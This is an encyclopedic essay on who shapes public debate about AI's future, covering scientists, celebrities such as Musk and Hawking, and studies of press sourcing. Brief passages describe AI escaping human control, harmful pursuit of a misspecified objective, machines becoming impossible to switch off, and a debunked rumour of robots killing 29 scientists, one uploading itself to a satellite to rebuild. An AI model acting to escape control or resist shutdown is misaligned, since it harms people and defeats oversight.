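# Who should speak about the future of AI: researchers, popular writers, celebrities and the press

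## The question and the people who have spoken on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. The field took its name from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and people have argued in public about its future for about as long as it has existed. Some of them build AI systems, but many do not, including physicists, philosophers, entrepreneurs, actors and a British prince, who have often spoken to larger audiences than any computer scientist could reach. Critics complain that famous people crowd out the experts. Defenders answer that experts alone would have reached hardly anyone, and that people who know how to build a machine don't necessarily know what it will do to the world.

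### What the argument is about

Discussions of "AI futures" combine several questions. When, if ever, will machines match people at every task? Who will still earn a living, and who will control the machines? Could AI systems escape human control? A person may know a great deal about one of these questions and little about the rest. An engineer who trains models has a sense of how fast AI is progressing but no particular training in labour markets, and the reverse is true of most economists.

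Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at reasoning, learning, planning and creative work over a wide range of tasks, according to *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile but useful survey of such ideas. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the 1960s, Jack Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, made an argument for how the first could lead to the second. A machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, especially Ray Kurzweil, developed this into the idea of a technological singularity, when progress becomes so fast that human and machine intelligence merge.

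Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A 2002 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea much of its academic standing. Grba objects that Bostrom also counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, which puts a nuclear holocaust in the same class as a fair and sustainable society that has stopped inventing things. This is a reasonable objection to the wide definition, but it does not apply to the narrower fear of extinction, the subject of most public warnings.

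Grba reads Bostrom as assuming that any intelligent actor will tend to dominate, and sees no reason why software with a fixed goal should invent domination as its ultimate purpose. But a superintelligence could do such harm without having domination as a goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, describes a simpler way it could happen in *Human Compatible* (2019). People give a machine an objective and a lot of control over the physical world, and the machine pursues the objective efficiently and damages whatever its makers forgot to include. Grba's deeper doubt is whether computation can reproduce human intelligence at all. This dispute may also matter less than it seems, since a machine need not think as people do to take their jobs or harm them.

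### Kinds of speaker

A *working researcher* is someone whose job is, or recently was, to build, study or test AI systems at a university, company or institute. A *popular writer* addresses the general public about AI through books, essays, blogs or videos, and may or may not have done research. A *celebrity* is someone who became famous outside AI, for example in acting, business or physics, or as a member of a royal family. *Company executives* run the firms that make or sell AI, including the frontier AI companies that train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples). *Campaigners* work to change opinion or law, usually for an organisation.

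One person can hold several of these roles. Max Tegmark is a physicist and machine learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the author of the popular book *Life 3.0*, and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organises open letters about AI. Elon Musk is harder to classify. Most people knew Musk for electric cars before they heard the warnings about AI, which makes Musk a celebrity in the sense used here. Musk also helped to launch OpenAI in 2015, and was the most prominent signatory when the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a pause in the development of more powerful models. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Musk was at that time quietly founding a competitor to the companies the letter addressed. A warning from Musk can therefore be a famous person's opinion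 or a competitor's tactic, and a newspaper reader has little chance of telling which.

### Who held the floor

Researchers were the first people to make large promises about AI in the press. In July 1958 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" over a report on the Perceptron, a room-sized machine at Cornell University. Its designer, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, told the paper that the machine would "grow wiser as it gains experience". It had 400 light sensors and learned to sort images with the help of an operator, who flipped a switch to tell it whether it was right or wrong. The Perceptron imitated only one neuron, but the Cornell computer scientist Kilian Weinberger says in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* that people heard someone could now build a brain that did everything humans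 do.

Researchers themselves helped raise expectations of AI. For *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2017) gathered some 1,800 articles published in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to the early 1970s, and read about a hundred from each magazine closely. The mathematician John Kemeny, for example, told readers in 1955 that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between a human being and a machine. Writers often responded to current failures by predicting future success. The magazines also published plenty of doubt. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. In a 1993 study of newspapers and opinion polls, C. Dianne Martin had argued that journalists exaggerated what early computers could do, while computer scientists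 tried to correct the exaggeration. Natale and Ballatore's study doesn't refute her account of newspapers, because both magazines had technically minded readers.

By 1970 the press was publishing researchers' own descriptions and predictions of AI. Darrach (1970), in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, took the phrase in the title from a young scientist at the Stanford Research Institute, who used it, apparently seriously, to introduce a box-shaped robot. *Life* also quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and *This week in The History of AI* reprints the quotation.

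Around the turn of the century, writers with an engineering background began to lead the discussion. Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and then, in 2005, *The Singularity Is Near*. Both books predicted that people would merge happily with their technology. The best-known reply was *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and to an advance copy of Kurzweil's book. One passage in the book described people handing over decisions to machines, a few at a time, because the machines decided better, until society depended on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. Joy discovered only on turning the page that the passage was by Theodore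 Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. He thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but that the passage still deserved an answer.

In the essay, Joy wrote that new work in molecular electronics had persuaded him that computer chips would keep improving at their usual exponential rate for another thirty years. By 2030, machines might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the intelligent robots that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were predicting. Joy grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices at the scale of molecules) because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-copying robot or microbe can multiply. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and protected information, whereas small groups might use the new technologies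 with knowledge alone. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, with no military authority to restrict access to them.

Joy rejected leaving Earth, because it would abandon most people, and building defensive shields, because they seemed about as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. The remaining option was "relinquishment", a decision not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge, modelled on the United States' abandonment of biological weapons and the treaties that followed. Joy admitted that policing such a ban in commercial laboratories would be very hard, and asked scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle "even at high personal cost".

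Joy's argument is weakest in the step from fast hardware to intelligent machines. Joy says little about how anyone would write the software, and concedes never having felt, in decades of designing programs and processors, that the work was leading to a machine that could think. The timetable came from Kurzweil, Moravec and some physicists. Joy was open about this, and claimed to enter the debate only "as a generalist". When colleagues objected that experts had written all of it before, Joy asked whether it had "reached people". That is still about the best short defence of the popular writer. Joy's position as chief scientist of Sun also helped the essay reach people. Karin (2000), a reply by the director of an American supercomputing partnership, opens with Joy's official posts, then mentions the "buzz" around the essay and an interview on CNN.

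*Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) provides a rough record of who spoke in Britain in the years after that. It surveys about 200 British newspaper articles from between 2007 and 2023, found by searching a news database for mentions of both AI and "existential risk". The search favours people who use that phrase, so it would miss someone who spent those years talking about AI and unemployment. Within those limits, the group of speakers is small. Kurzweil drops out after 2007. In 2012 Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, helped to set up a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, which some tabloids renamed the centre for Terminator studies. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors, including Russell and Tegmark, published a warning in the *Independent* prompted by a Hollywood film. The same year, Musk tweeted that AI was potentially "more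 dangerous than nukes", and Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*. Musk, Bostrom and Rees then continued to appear in the coverage for years.

In 2023, people within the AI field began to warn about its dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and spoke about the danger. In March, more than a thousand people signed a letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. In May, hundreds of academics and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

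Two years later, entertainers joined the discussion. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a thirty-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the modern field, signed it. So did Prince Harry and Meghan, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. The institute titled its announcement *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, putting scientists first. The headline on O'Brien's report began with Harry and Meghan and named no scientists, though the report mentioned Hinton, Bengio and Russell further down. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," Tegmark told O'Brien,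 and seemed pleased with the change. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures on the statement's page.

Online creators had also joined in. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers whom someone had likely paid to promote articles largely friendly to the AI industry. In September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI on social media of "gambling with our lives", and appeared on CNN the following night. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) documented staff at the big companies agreeing in public. Coxon feared AI improving itself, which was the subject of Good's argument in the 1960s. Within two days of the resignation, Cheng (2026) wrote about it for TheWrap, a site that covers Hollywood, in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to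 Ask*. Within a week, Brumfiel (2026) took up the question on American public radio in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*.

### AI at the end of 2026

AI systems have changed a good deal during this argument, and lately very fast. In October 2025 O'Brien reported that mathematicians had ridiculed OpenAI because one of its researchers credited ChatGPT with solving open problems when it had only found the answers online. By December 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. More than a billion people use AI.

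Much of the leading research now happens inside those companies, which have stronger models than the ones they have released. Rosenblatt, by contrast, built the Perceptron at a university and described the work in a book that any student could read. A professor in 2026 can test the models on sale but can mostly only reason about the rest. So a reporter who ignores the celebrities and asks researchers what the newest systems can do will often be asking employees of the firms under discussion, or someone like Coxon who has just left one.

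## The complaint about famous outsiders

In July 2017 Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was the biggest risk civilisation faced, and that they should regulate it before it was too late. Two days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had once headed the AI laboratory. According to LeVine (2017), in *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, Brooks proposed talking instead about regulating the self-driving system in Musk's own cars. In an interview that week, Brooks named Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees among the people who call AI an existential threat, and said that what they had in common was that "they don't work in AI". People who do, he added, know how hard it is to get anything working well enough to sell. *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), a blog post that reproduced the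 exchange, approvingly contrasted a man who builds robots with "the famous guys who fret most in public about them".

Two years earlier Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People often quote the two remarks together, but Brooks was objecting to the speakers, while Ng thought the worry was premature, an objection that would apply just as well to a warning from a professor of computer science. Ng's comparison also looks weaker now than it did in 2015.

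Ford (2018) put the complaint bluntly in *Architects of Intelligence*, saying that several very prominent people had weighed in on the danger, "none of whom are actual AI experts". Ford, a popular writer, interviewed 23 people for the book. Most were AI researchers, but one was the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Set out as an argument, the complaint goes like this:

1. The people whom the public hears most on the future of AI have no research career in it.
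2. They therefore lack the knowledge that the question needs.
3. Researchers hold different views, which few people hear.
4. This misleads the public and governments.
5. So researchers should lead the debate.

Much of this complaint can be checked. Anyone with a newspaper archive can count how often journalists quote celebrities and researchers, and surveys can show whether the two groups disagree. It is harder to show that the coverage misleads people, because that takes evidence both that the audience believed a claim and that the claim was false. Hawking said in 2016 that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. That may be unhelpfully vague, but nobody has shown that it is false.

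The claim about knowledge is only partly factual. Hawking did not build AI systems, but whether someone needs to have built one to judge what might happen when machines outthink people depends on which kinds of expertise that judgment requires.

The conclusion is a judgment about who ought to speak, and it doesn't follow from the facts alone. It also depends on a principle, roughly that the people who build a technology should lead the discussion of how it affects everyone else. Few people would accept that principle if it meant oil engineers should lead the discussion of climate policy.

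### Galanos's chronology

The most developed academic version of the complaint comes from Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of science and technology. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) compiled a chronology of press warnings and policy documents from 2014 to 2018. In the warnings, prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs said that AI threatens human existence. The policy documents came from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos uses the order of events to show how the warnings built up a picture of AI as an existential threat, and to trace that picture into the documents. Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and Max Tegmark are the central figures.

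Galanos calls such people "expanding experts", defined in the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as leading scientists who use prestige from one field to become spokespeople in another. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans had mostly asked a different question, whether ordinary citizens can acquire expertise that scientists would recognise. Galanos's definition fits Hawking very well. It fits Musk less well, since Musk's prestige came from companies and not from science. It fits Tegmark only for a while, because Tegmark went on to do machine learning research. The complaint no longer applies to people who do the work of the new field, because they have changed fields.

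The chain begins with Hawking's 2014 article in the *Independent*. That October, Musk guessed that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. Gates then cited another famous outsider when he agreed "with Elon Musk and some others", a remark that also appears in the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). Galanos reports that proposals in 2016 for regulating AI and robotics often cited Hawking by name. AI experts were largely absent from these debates, Galanos found, and the paper's recommendations include bringing them in and studying the links between the prestigious commentators and the new institutes that study future risks.

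People often quote Hawking on AI, even since his death. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a PubAffairs Bruxelles article on European strategy, opens with his line that AI could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation, or the worst. The opening remarks at a recent hearing of the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights quoted "the late Stephen Hawking". At another of the committee's hearings, the witness Kay Firth-Butterfield recalled that in 2014 probably only Hawking "and a few of us" were thinking about these issues.

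But a document can quote Hawking without being influenced by him in any other way. A chronology shows that the warnings came before the documents, but this order doesn't establish that the warnings caused the documents, because something else could have caused both. One good candidate is the rapid improvement of machine learning in these years, including a DeepMind program's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Another is a widely circulated 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne on how many jobs computers could take over. According to Galanos's own thesis, it served as evidence for regulating AI. Osborne is a machine learning researcher, so at least one alarm that reached policymakers came partly from inside the field.

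Lawmakers may sometimes have influenced famous outsiders, rather than the other way round. In a column on AI policy, Verhofstadt (2017), a senior member of the European Parliament, cited Hawking for pointing out that European lawmakers had already started work. The Parliament had adopted a resolution on robotics that February. In a passage that Statewatch's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics, governance and policy challenges* reproduces, the policy analyst Andrea Renda complains that "noise and fear" had tainted the debate, citing the Parliament's earlier report on robotics, which invokes Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, a novel about two centuries older than Hawking's article, on its opening page.

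Policy also did not go in the direction Hawking and Musk had urged. Writing for the European Parliament's research service, Boucher (2019) described self-replicating robots with extreme consequences for humanity as "a speculated and unlikely future" in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, and asked for arguments about specific methods and timeframes. Galanos's thesis concludes that governments came to see AI as a narrow technical field with little connection to the old ambition of replicating intelligence.

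The warnings may still have put AI on the agenda sooner, or made it easier for officials to get a minister's attention. Finding out would require reading successive drafts and minutes, or asking the people who wrote the documents. Galanos interviewed researchers instead, and cut a planned chapter on policy from the thesis for lack of space. The thesis quotes a historian's remark that a chronology "shapes the historical argument". One way it does so is through the choice of what to include. A fairer test would include policy documents that mention no celebrity, and compare their recommendations with those of the documents that do.

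An older British case has better evidence. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded British science, commissioned Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess AI. He concluded that no part of the field had delivered the major impact its researchers had promised, and some lean years followed. The historian Jon Agar, whose work Galanos uses, found archival evidence that the council had steered Lighthill towards that verdict. Lighthill was a very influential outsider who thought AI was overrated, so anyone who objects on principle to outsiders judging AI has to object to him as well.

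### What the specialists told Galanos

For the thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2020. Nineteen belonged to one research centre run jointly by two universities. Most were academics, though sixteen reported strong ties to industry. Four were women. They appear under joke pseudonyms such as Dalia Virtualia and Edmond Intelligendson.

The interviewees did complain that hype might lead the public to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Several worried about another "AI winter", a period when disappointed funders withdraw. But many also admitted to exaggerating a little, because grants depend on it. "Virtualia" described a psychologist who wanted to try a small desktop robot with autistic children. Colleagues warned him not to promise speech recognition, which did not yet work on children's voices, but the social scientists on an internal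 selection panel would not let the proposal through unless he promised it. Another interviewee, who applies machine learning to construction, said that reviewers would turn down a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it didn't use the term AI.

A veteran of the field from the 1980s gave a kinder reading of its founders' famous bad forecasts. He thought their claims about what machines would soon do were "motivational statements", meant to make people want to join in, and that it was unfair to judge them as predictions. He suspected that politicians were now making the same mistake with claims about deep learning. He may well be right about the founders' intent, but that does little to help readers who took them at their word. If researchers are to lead the debate, the public needs to know which of their statements are forecasts.

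The interviews also show that researchers went unheard partly because they chose, understandably, to stay quiet. Galanos found that after earlier disappointments, AI researchers mostly avoided talking publicly about the future and did not press their claims when governments discussed regulation.

The specialists also could not agree on what AI is. Some gave definitions, while others thought that defining it was impossible or pointless, which makes it difficult to say who the experts are. Galanos thinks that outsiders' assessments have persistently harmed the field, which supports the complaint, but also concludes that there is no way to tell who should have the right to judge AI, because the field set out with such a wide scope. This removes most of the basis for the complaint's conclusion.

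The interviews are good evidence that the pressure to overpromise exists inside universities, but they can't reliably show how common it is. They covered only twenty-five people, mostly from one centre, who don't represent the whole profession. The interviews also predate ChatGPT, and Galanos did not sample the large American companies, which make most of the grandest promises.

### Who is an outsider?

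The story of famous outsiders usually starts with Hawking's 2014 article, but he wrote it with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, as well as Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be our worst mistake ever. If a superior alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, we would not just tell it to call when it got here, but that was roughly how we were treating AI. The *Independent*'s headline named only Hawking, and three years later Brooks also left Russell out of his list of people alarmed about AI.

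Russell's name on the article weakens the argument against it, though it doesn't make the article right. If a leading AI researcher and a famous physicist make the same claim in the same article, the physicist's inexperience in AI is no reason to reject the claim, because a critic would still have to answer Russell.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 is a similar case. Hawking and Musk signed it, and so did many working researchers, among them Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig of Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The letter was a mild call for research on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable, so that the systems would do what people want. A researcher could sign it and still think that fears of extinction were silly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites LeCun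 as putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as putting it at 99%. So the letter shows that researchers took part in the debate early, but not that they shared Musk's fears. Researchers' estimates also differ so much that they have no single view for famous people to drown out.

A second letter, in the summer of 2015, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Nerlich's survey of the British press, which draws on the *Sunday Times* for the letter, describes the signatories as "Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists". The complaint about who gets heard can look quite different depending on whether one counts signatures, where researchers outnumbered celebrities many times over, or headlines, which focused on Hawking.

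Some researchers who said something different did get little attention. Nerlich points to Nigel Shadbolt, a British computer scientist who told the *Guardian* in January 2015 that fairly stupid programs could become an existential risk if they ran at a large enough scale, much as Ebola does harm without thinking. She considered him a lone voice in increasingly alarmist coverage.

AI researchers could reach Parliament more easily than the newspapers. Bryson (2018), an AI researcher, lists her testimony to the House of Lords committee on AI, her advice to a parliamentary group, and two corrections she would have made to a talk by Bostrom if she had spoken after him. Galanos's thesis itself cites evidence to the Lords from Aaron Sloman, who had worked on AI since the 1970s. These examples are hard to reconcile with an "overall absence of experts", at least in Britain. More recently, *Making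 AI Inevitable* (2025) describes policy leaders as often deferring to a community of AI experts, though in that community computer scientists overlap with technology executives and think-tank staff.

Outsiders have also spoken on both sides. In 2018 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed Musk's warnings. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments* (Morris, 2018) reports Musk's dismay that "even Pinker" did not understand the difference between the narrow AI in a car and general AI. Musk, a famous outsider himself, was telling another that he lacked the expertise to comment. The bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes an essay on "the myth of a superhuman AI" by Kevin Kelly, a magazine editor. People who discount Hawking for not working in AI rarely discount Pinker and Kelly, though they should for the same reason.

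*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) objects to this selective use of the complaint. An American think tank had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", a label that by implication also applied to some of the most eminent computer scientists in history. The paper argues that such name-calling makes the debate look illegitimate without answering the arguments.

### The twenty-nine scientists

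At a convention in February 2018, Linda Moulton Howe, an American UFO investigator, claimed that robots had shot and killed 29 Japanese scientists who were building them. Citing an anonymous whistleblower, she said that this had happened the previous August and that the authorities had covered it up. She also said that the survivors had destroyed the robots, but that one had already uploaded itself to a satellite and was working out how to rebuild itself. That December, someone posted the clip on YouTube with a caption that changed the location to South Korea.

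Beth Singler, an anthropologist at Cambridge, followed the story as it spread on Twitter and was interested in where its authority came from. Howe played clips of Musk and Hawking in the talk and treated them as the people to listen to. Howe also had authority of her own, as a former environmental journalist with a regional Emmy award. Singler explains why people listen to Musk on AI using the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charismatic authority, which rests on a speaker's personal appeal. She adds that the subject itself has appeal, and that prestige from other sciences makes it more respectable.

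The story is an extreme case of what the complaint predicts, with famous outsiders lending weight to nonsense. But it also relies on the authority of researchers. The victims are scientists who supposedly knew the machines best, and their deaths are presented as proof that the machines are dangerous. Someone who can invent 29 experts could have made up a similar story without Hawking, even if journalists had quoted only computer scientists. The story was also small by the standards of viral rumours, as Singler says, so it cannot show how celebrity warnings affect most people.

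Singler heard this complaint at a conference, where another speaker dismissed Hawking, Musk and Ray Kurzweil for talking outside their fields. The speaker also said that real AI did not exist yet, and would not accept people who worked on machine vision as AI experts. By that standard, there were no experts to replace the celebrities. Singler thought such a strict standard would also exclude anthropologists, philosophers and sociologists with something useful to say. She noted that people had introduced her as an AI expert too, although she had never claimed to build AI.

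## How news organisations choose whom to quote

Rodney Brooks blamed famous people for fretting about AI in public, but reporters chose to print what they said. Reporters make that choice quickly, using habits that suit a newsroom and favour certain kinds of speaker whatever the topic. They seldom work out who knows most about the subject.

### From event to quotation

A story usually needs a recent event to justify it, such as a product launch, a lawsuit or an open letter. Journalists call this a peg. A professor's long-held opinion does not provide one, however well founded. Companies can create pegs by announcing things, and a public quarrel works even better. Anthropic's executives had been making much the same points about safety for years before the company's press coverage grew sharply. In *Perceptions of AI*, written for CARMA, a firm that analyses the media for public relations departments,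 Sanchis (2026) found that Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026. Sanchis attributes the rise to the company's clashes with the American government over export controls and military AI.

Once reporters have a reason to run a story, they need people to comment, often within hours. Some of the best evidence on how they choose comes from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, an Oxford research centre. In 2019 its researchers interviewed British technology journalists and AI researchers for *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* Media scholars have documented for decades that reporters on most subjects turn to officials and other elite sources. These sources have gained influence over science and technology news as generalists have taken over more of the reporting. Generalists can't easily tell a strong machine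 learning researcher from a weak one, so they rely on job titles.

Press offices make it easier for news organisations to choose whom to quote. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute that they received at least one email a day mentioning AI. Some of the journalists it spoke to strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Universities also have press offices, but many cannot spend as much on them as a large technology company does.

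Communications staff also advise executives on what to say. In 2024 the payments company Klarna boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Axios, chief executives have since become more careful about linking AI to job cuts, because investors want proof that the spending pays off and employees don't want to hear that they are replaceable. So executives who start to sound milder about unemployment may have changed their forecast or may just be following advice.

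Reporters then go back to whoever was useful last time. A new source takes time to find and may say nothing quotable. One journalist admitted that broadcasters in particular stick for perhaps too long with "somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well". Reporters at tabloids and online outlets also have traffic targets, which push them towards topics that have drawn readers before.

Reporters also reuse each other's quotations. One tabloid reporter said that rewriting material someone else had gathered was "bridging the line with stealing". A quotation from one interview can therefore appear in many papers, and readers may think that several reporters independently chose the same expert.

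These last two habits can make one person famous and leave someone equally good unknown. Suppose two researchers explain things equally well and each has appeared in one article. If every later reporter picks one of them at random, with odds proportional to their past appearances, there is an even chance that one of them will have more than three-quarters of the quotations in the long run. Luck in the first few articles largely decides which one. Real reporters are less mechanical, but the example shows that one researcher can get far more attention than another of equal ability.

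Who gets quoted may also depend a great deal on the contacts of a few reporters. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier analysis of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets over eleven years. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them.

### British coverage in 2018

Before ChatGPT, British news outlets relied more on industry sources for AI stories than on academics or government. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes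 to sex robots. About 33% of the sources came from industry, most of them chief executives or other senior managers. About 17% were academics, and roughly a third as many came from government.

Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, a remarkable share for one person, which gives some support to the complaint about celebrities. But the figure counts all articles that mention Musk, whether or not they quote a warning from him, and some may well have been about cars. It also cannot be compared directly with the academics' 17%, which is a share of sources rather than articles.

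The imbalance arises when editors choose a new phone as the AI story of the day, because an article about a phone will reasonably quote its manufacturer. Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the coverage often amplified self-interested claims about what AI could do and presented AI as a solution to public problems, with little acknowledgement that anyone disputed this. Right-leaning papers stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination, and this difference presumably affected which academics they contacted.

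### The scholars reporters mention

Newspapers that want to quote an academic also have to choose which one. For the 2019 study, the Reuters Institute researchers looked for people with academic email addresses whose Google Scholar profiles listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as a speciality, and selected the 150 most cited in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. They then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets from September 1980 to September 2019 for each name together with words related to AI.

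In each country, ten people received most of the mentions (76.9% in Britain and 70% in the United States). More than half of the 300 scholars had no mentions, although together they had more than half of the citations. The ten most cited scholars received only 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States. Ryazanov and colleagues later summarised this study as showing that the ten *most cited* scholars took up 70% of the media space, which is nearly the opposite of what it found.

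Only twelve people in the two countries had more than thirty news mentions each. Together they had 64.1% of the mentions and 5.9% of the citations, and the other 288 had the rest. The twelve therefore had about 28 times as many mentions per citation as everyone else. Nine of them had strong ties to industry, ten were men, and two were philosophers.

The researchers modelled mentions with a negative binomial regression, which is standard for counts where most people score near zero and a few score very high. They included five characteristics, among them citations, length of career, gender and industry affiliation. Citations had no statistically significant relation to mentions. Industry affiliation was the strongest predictor. In Britain, scholars affiliated with a company got an estimated 34.6 times as many mentions as other scholars, and in the United States 20.6 times as many.

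Those two multipliers are shaky, as the researchers themselves say. The plain averages give smaller but still very large gaps. In Britain, the 20 industry-affiliated scholars had 56.6% of the mentions, about eight and a half times as many per person as the other 130. In the United States, the 29 industry-affiliated scholars had 71.9%, nearly eleven times as many per person as the rest. Across both countries, industry-affiliated scholars were about 16% of the sample and had 64.8% of the mentions and 18.3% of the citations.

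Academics who work for companies may have been well known before they were hired, so joining a company did not necessarily make them famous. Companies have hired many prominent academics, and one journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". Company researchers may also have done more that counted as news, such as building a program that beat a Go champion. Citations measure how much other researchers use someone's work, which is only a rough guide to whether that person can say anything useful about the future. A highly cited specialist in image compression may well have turned reporters down, and would have been right to do so.

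Women made up 6% of the 300 highly cited scholars and received 6.7% of the mentions, so most of the gender imbalance in mentions was already in the list. But their share differed by country, with eight American women receiving 11.4% of the American mentions and ten British women receiving 1.4% of the British ones.

The study cannot show whether celebrities drown out scholars, because its sample contained only scholars and did not include Musk or Stephen Hawking. The 70% is a share of the mentions of those 150 academics, not of everything the newspapers printed about AI.

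### Sweden's opinion pages

Opinion pages work differently, because people often submit articles and editors choose among them. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched a Swedish newspaper archive for debate and opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, more than any other group, which should encourage critics of celebrity commentary. People from companies wrote 15, politicians 14, people from non-governmental organisations 10, and teams from companies and universities the other 4.

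Three readers, with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science respectively, sorted the articles by the main kind of risk each discussed. Thirty-two were not mainly about risk. Thirty-one dealt with concrete, present problems such as unreliable facial recognition. Eleven dealt with long-term risk, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence, and academics wrote or co-wrote ten of those.

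No computer scientist wrote any of the eleven pieces. The breakdown by discipline has fifteen entries for computer science, thirteen classed as short-term risk and two as no risk. The academics who warned about long-term risk came from mathematics, economics, philosophy, neuroscience, data science and physics. One mathematician wrote all four of the mathematics pieces.

This is probably the best available evidence for the complaint that outsiders do the warning, but it is thin. The entries by discipline add up to 53, well above the number of articles with an academic author, so articles by several people were evidently counted more than once. With only eleven long-term pieces, one prolific mathematician noticeably affects the count. The views of computer scientists who didn't write in are unknown, as are the submissions the editors rejected. Abroad, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were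 warning about the long term in the last months of the period.

Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the study, had also taken part in the debate. On 18 February 2023 the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published an article co-written by Johansson, with a headline that translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Bruinsma and colleagues disclose this, and had another reader classify Johansson's articles.

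### Counts since ChatGPT

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, news organisations needed commentators for many more stories. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the release. Coverage rose tenfold and centred more on experts and political leaders than before.

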